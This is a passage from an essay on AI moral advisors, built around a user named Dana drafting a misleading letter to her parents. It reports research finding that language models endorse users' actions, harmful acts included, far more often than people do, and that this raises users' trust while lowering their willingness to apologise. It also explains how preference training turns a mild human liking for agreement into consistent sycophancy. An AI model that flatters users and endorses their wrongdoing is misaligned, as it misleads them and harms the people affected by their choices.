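Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They counted how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to average three results:

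- On general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
- On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The rates for general advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear position. The typical model clearly approved or disapproved in only 885 of 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of 6,560 cases involving harmful acts. So the models endorsed nearly half of the harmful acts on which they took a side, not nearly half of all the harmful acts. The Reddit result is clearer evidence of sycophancy, though the Reddit users had heard only one side of each story and could have been wrong.

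Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable; its instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The table compares people who got sycophantic advice with those who didn't.

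| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the wording nor the label detectably changed these effects, so telling Dana that her advice comes from an AI would probably not protect her. The effects were stronger among people who thought the source was objective, which is worrying for an advisor whose appeal is its impartiality.

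All three experiments compared two kinds of advice and had no group without advice, so they can't show how much agreement made people less willing to apologise and how much the other advice made them more willing. They also measured people's intentions rather than their actions. Some people in the live chats may have been in the right, in which case being less willing to apologise was not a mistake.

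Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. This helps explain how such models arise, because developers commonly train models on people's comparisons of answers. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but one takes the user's side and people prefer it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that answer's score is about 0.4 higher. A model that only maximised the score would choose the agreeable answer every time, so training can turn a mild human preference into a consistent behaviour. Developers usually limit how much training can change the model, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

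*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response to the study in the journal *Science*, calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences. The people on the other side of a conflict also have no say in that training. Dana might give the advisor the highest rating for a letter that got her parents to move, but nobody would ask her parents to rate it.

### Telling people and showing them

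Making the advisor more willing to disagree would not be enough if Dana simply did what it said. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two ways to learn from someone. Sonja relies on Rahij's word if he tells her that it is raining, but she sees for herself if he points at the window. Advice can similarly work by authority or by inspiration, and the paper argues that moral advisors should work by inspiration.

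People can safely defer to an advisor on the date of a battle, but deferring on moral questions has drawbacks. If Dana knows that the advisor disapproves of her letter but not why, she can't apply the reason to the next thing she is tempted to hide. Members of a community also owe one another some moral thinking of their own, since otherwise nobody would notice when the authorities were wrong. And people develop good character through practice, which they don't get if someone else does the thinking.

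The last point raises the worry of moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities through lack of use. Landes and colleagues compare it to the way relying on satellite navigation weakens people's ability to find their own way. A driver might accept that loss in exchange for other skills, but Landes and colleagues argue that moral skills are valuable in themselves. If the advisor stopped working, someone who had only followed its instructions might make worse moral decisions than before they started using it. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy, and no study described here has measured people's moral skills before and after a long period of using an advisor.

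Landes and colleagues share Lara's worry that even advisors built on the user's own values invite deference, and add that people may feel their moral work is over once they have entered their values. However, Landes and colleagues count iSAGE, which is also personalised, among the advisors that inspire, because it is meant to make people reflect on their record. So how an advisor uses what it knows about Dana may matter more than whether it is personalised.

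Whether advice inspires people to think depends on more than its wording. Dana could easily hear the question "Are you sure you want to leave out the nurse?" as an order, and a flat statement can make her think if she treats it as something to test. The designers therefore have to influence how users regard the advisor, which is difficult because people stop thinking if they trust it completely and ignore it if they don't take it seriously. Giving reasons may not be enough to make people think, since people in experiments followed sensible-sounding advice about as readily without reasons as with them.

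### Several mentors instead of one advisor

Volkman and Gabriels would replace the single advisor with a group of AI mentors, each trained in a different moral tradition. A virtual Epictetus, Confucius and Socrates would argue with the user and with one another, but the user would remain in charge. Volkman and Gabriels criticise Lara's Socratic assistant for its neutrality, since the real Socrates had a point of view, and they doubt that bland questions can teach much.

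Under this plan, a Confucian mentor might ask Dana whether deceiving her parents is compatible with respecting them, while a Stoic one might ask why she is trying to control a choice that isn't hers. The plan would succeed if she could take part in the argument with more clarity and sensitivity, as a good philosophy student does, whether or not any mentor was right. Volkman and Gabriels admit that this would make moral decisions harder and consider that an advantage.

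Developers could add the mentors one at a time, and language models can already imitate particular philosophers. But Dana could keep consulting whichever mentor agreed with her. If all the mentors ran on one language model, they might share its leanings despite their different names. Someone also has to choose which traditions to include, though including many gives that person less power than the designer of a single advisor has.

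### What the advisor could do about the letter

A fixed limit, like the "moral filters" Giubilini and Savulescu propose, would not stop Dana's letter. The letter breaks no law, and a rule against omitting information would forbid much ordinary tact. The limit would matter if she asked the advisor to invent a warning from her father's doctor. Lang considers excluding views that fall outside present-day moral debate. This would rule out the eugenicist's views, but he notes that many poor values would remain.

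The advisor could instead point out conflicts among Dana's values. She has told it that she doesn't want to make decisions about visiting out of guilt, so it could ask whether she wants her parents to decide where to live that way. The advisor wouldn't be bringing in any outside morality, and she may well drop that part of the letter. But she could answer that her parents are in danger and she isn't, which would make her consistent without making the letter more honest. With the eugenicist, the advisor might find no conflict to point out.

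To present the best opposing case, the advisor would argue that the parents know the risk of another fall and have chosen to accept it, and that they can't choose properly if their daughter hides an alternative. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* explains that Mill valued such opposition partly because opponents may be right or hold part of the truth. Under this rule, the advisor can raise a consideration that is missing from Dana's profile. It would also give the eugenicist an argument to answer, though he might only get better at answering it.

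The advisor should not count a change of mind as success. A person whose rating moves towards the middle of a scale may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the advisor.

Dana could also talk to other people. Her brother would have to live with the result, her father's doctor knows how dangerous the house is, and her parents could tell her what they would give up by leaving it. Lang wants users to stay open to influences outside the chat, and in the earlier paper he expects many advisors to encourage this. Talking to others is the best answer to the worry that personal advice isolates people, and it gives the people affected a voice. But Dana may choose friends who take her side, and the eugenicist may choose other eugenicists. An advisor that referred every difficult question to someone else would also be of little use.

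How hard the advisor should press depends on who would be harmed. If Dana flies for an ordinary weekend against her own better judgment, a question about her values is probably enough. With the letter, her parents could lose their home, and they can't object to an omission they don't know about. The advisor should raise the conflict over guilt and argue her parents' case even if she hasn't asked, then suggest that she call her brother before she sends anything.

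If she still wants to hide the nurse, the advisor could help her describe her fears and make an honest case for the flat, but decline to help with the omission and tell her why. That would impose a moral view on her to some extent, but she could still write the letter herself, and she would know which parts of the advice came from her own values.
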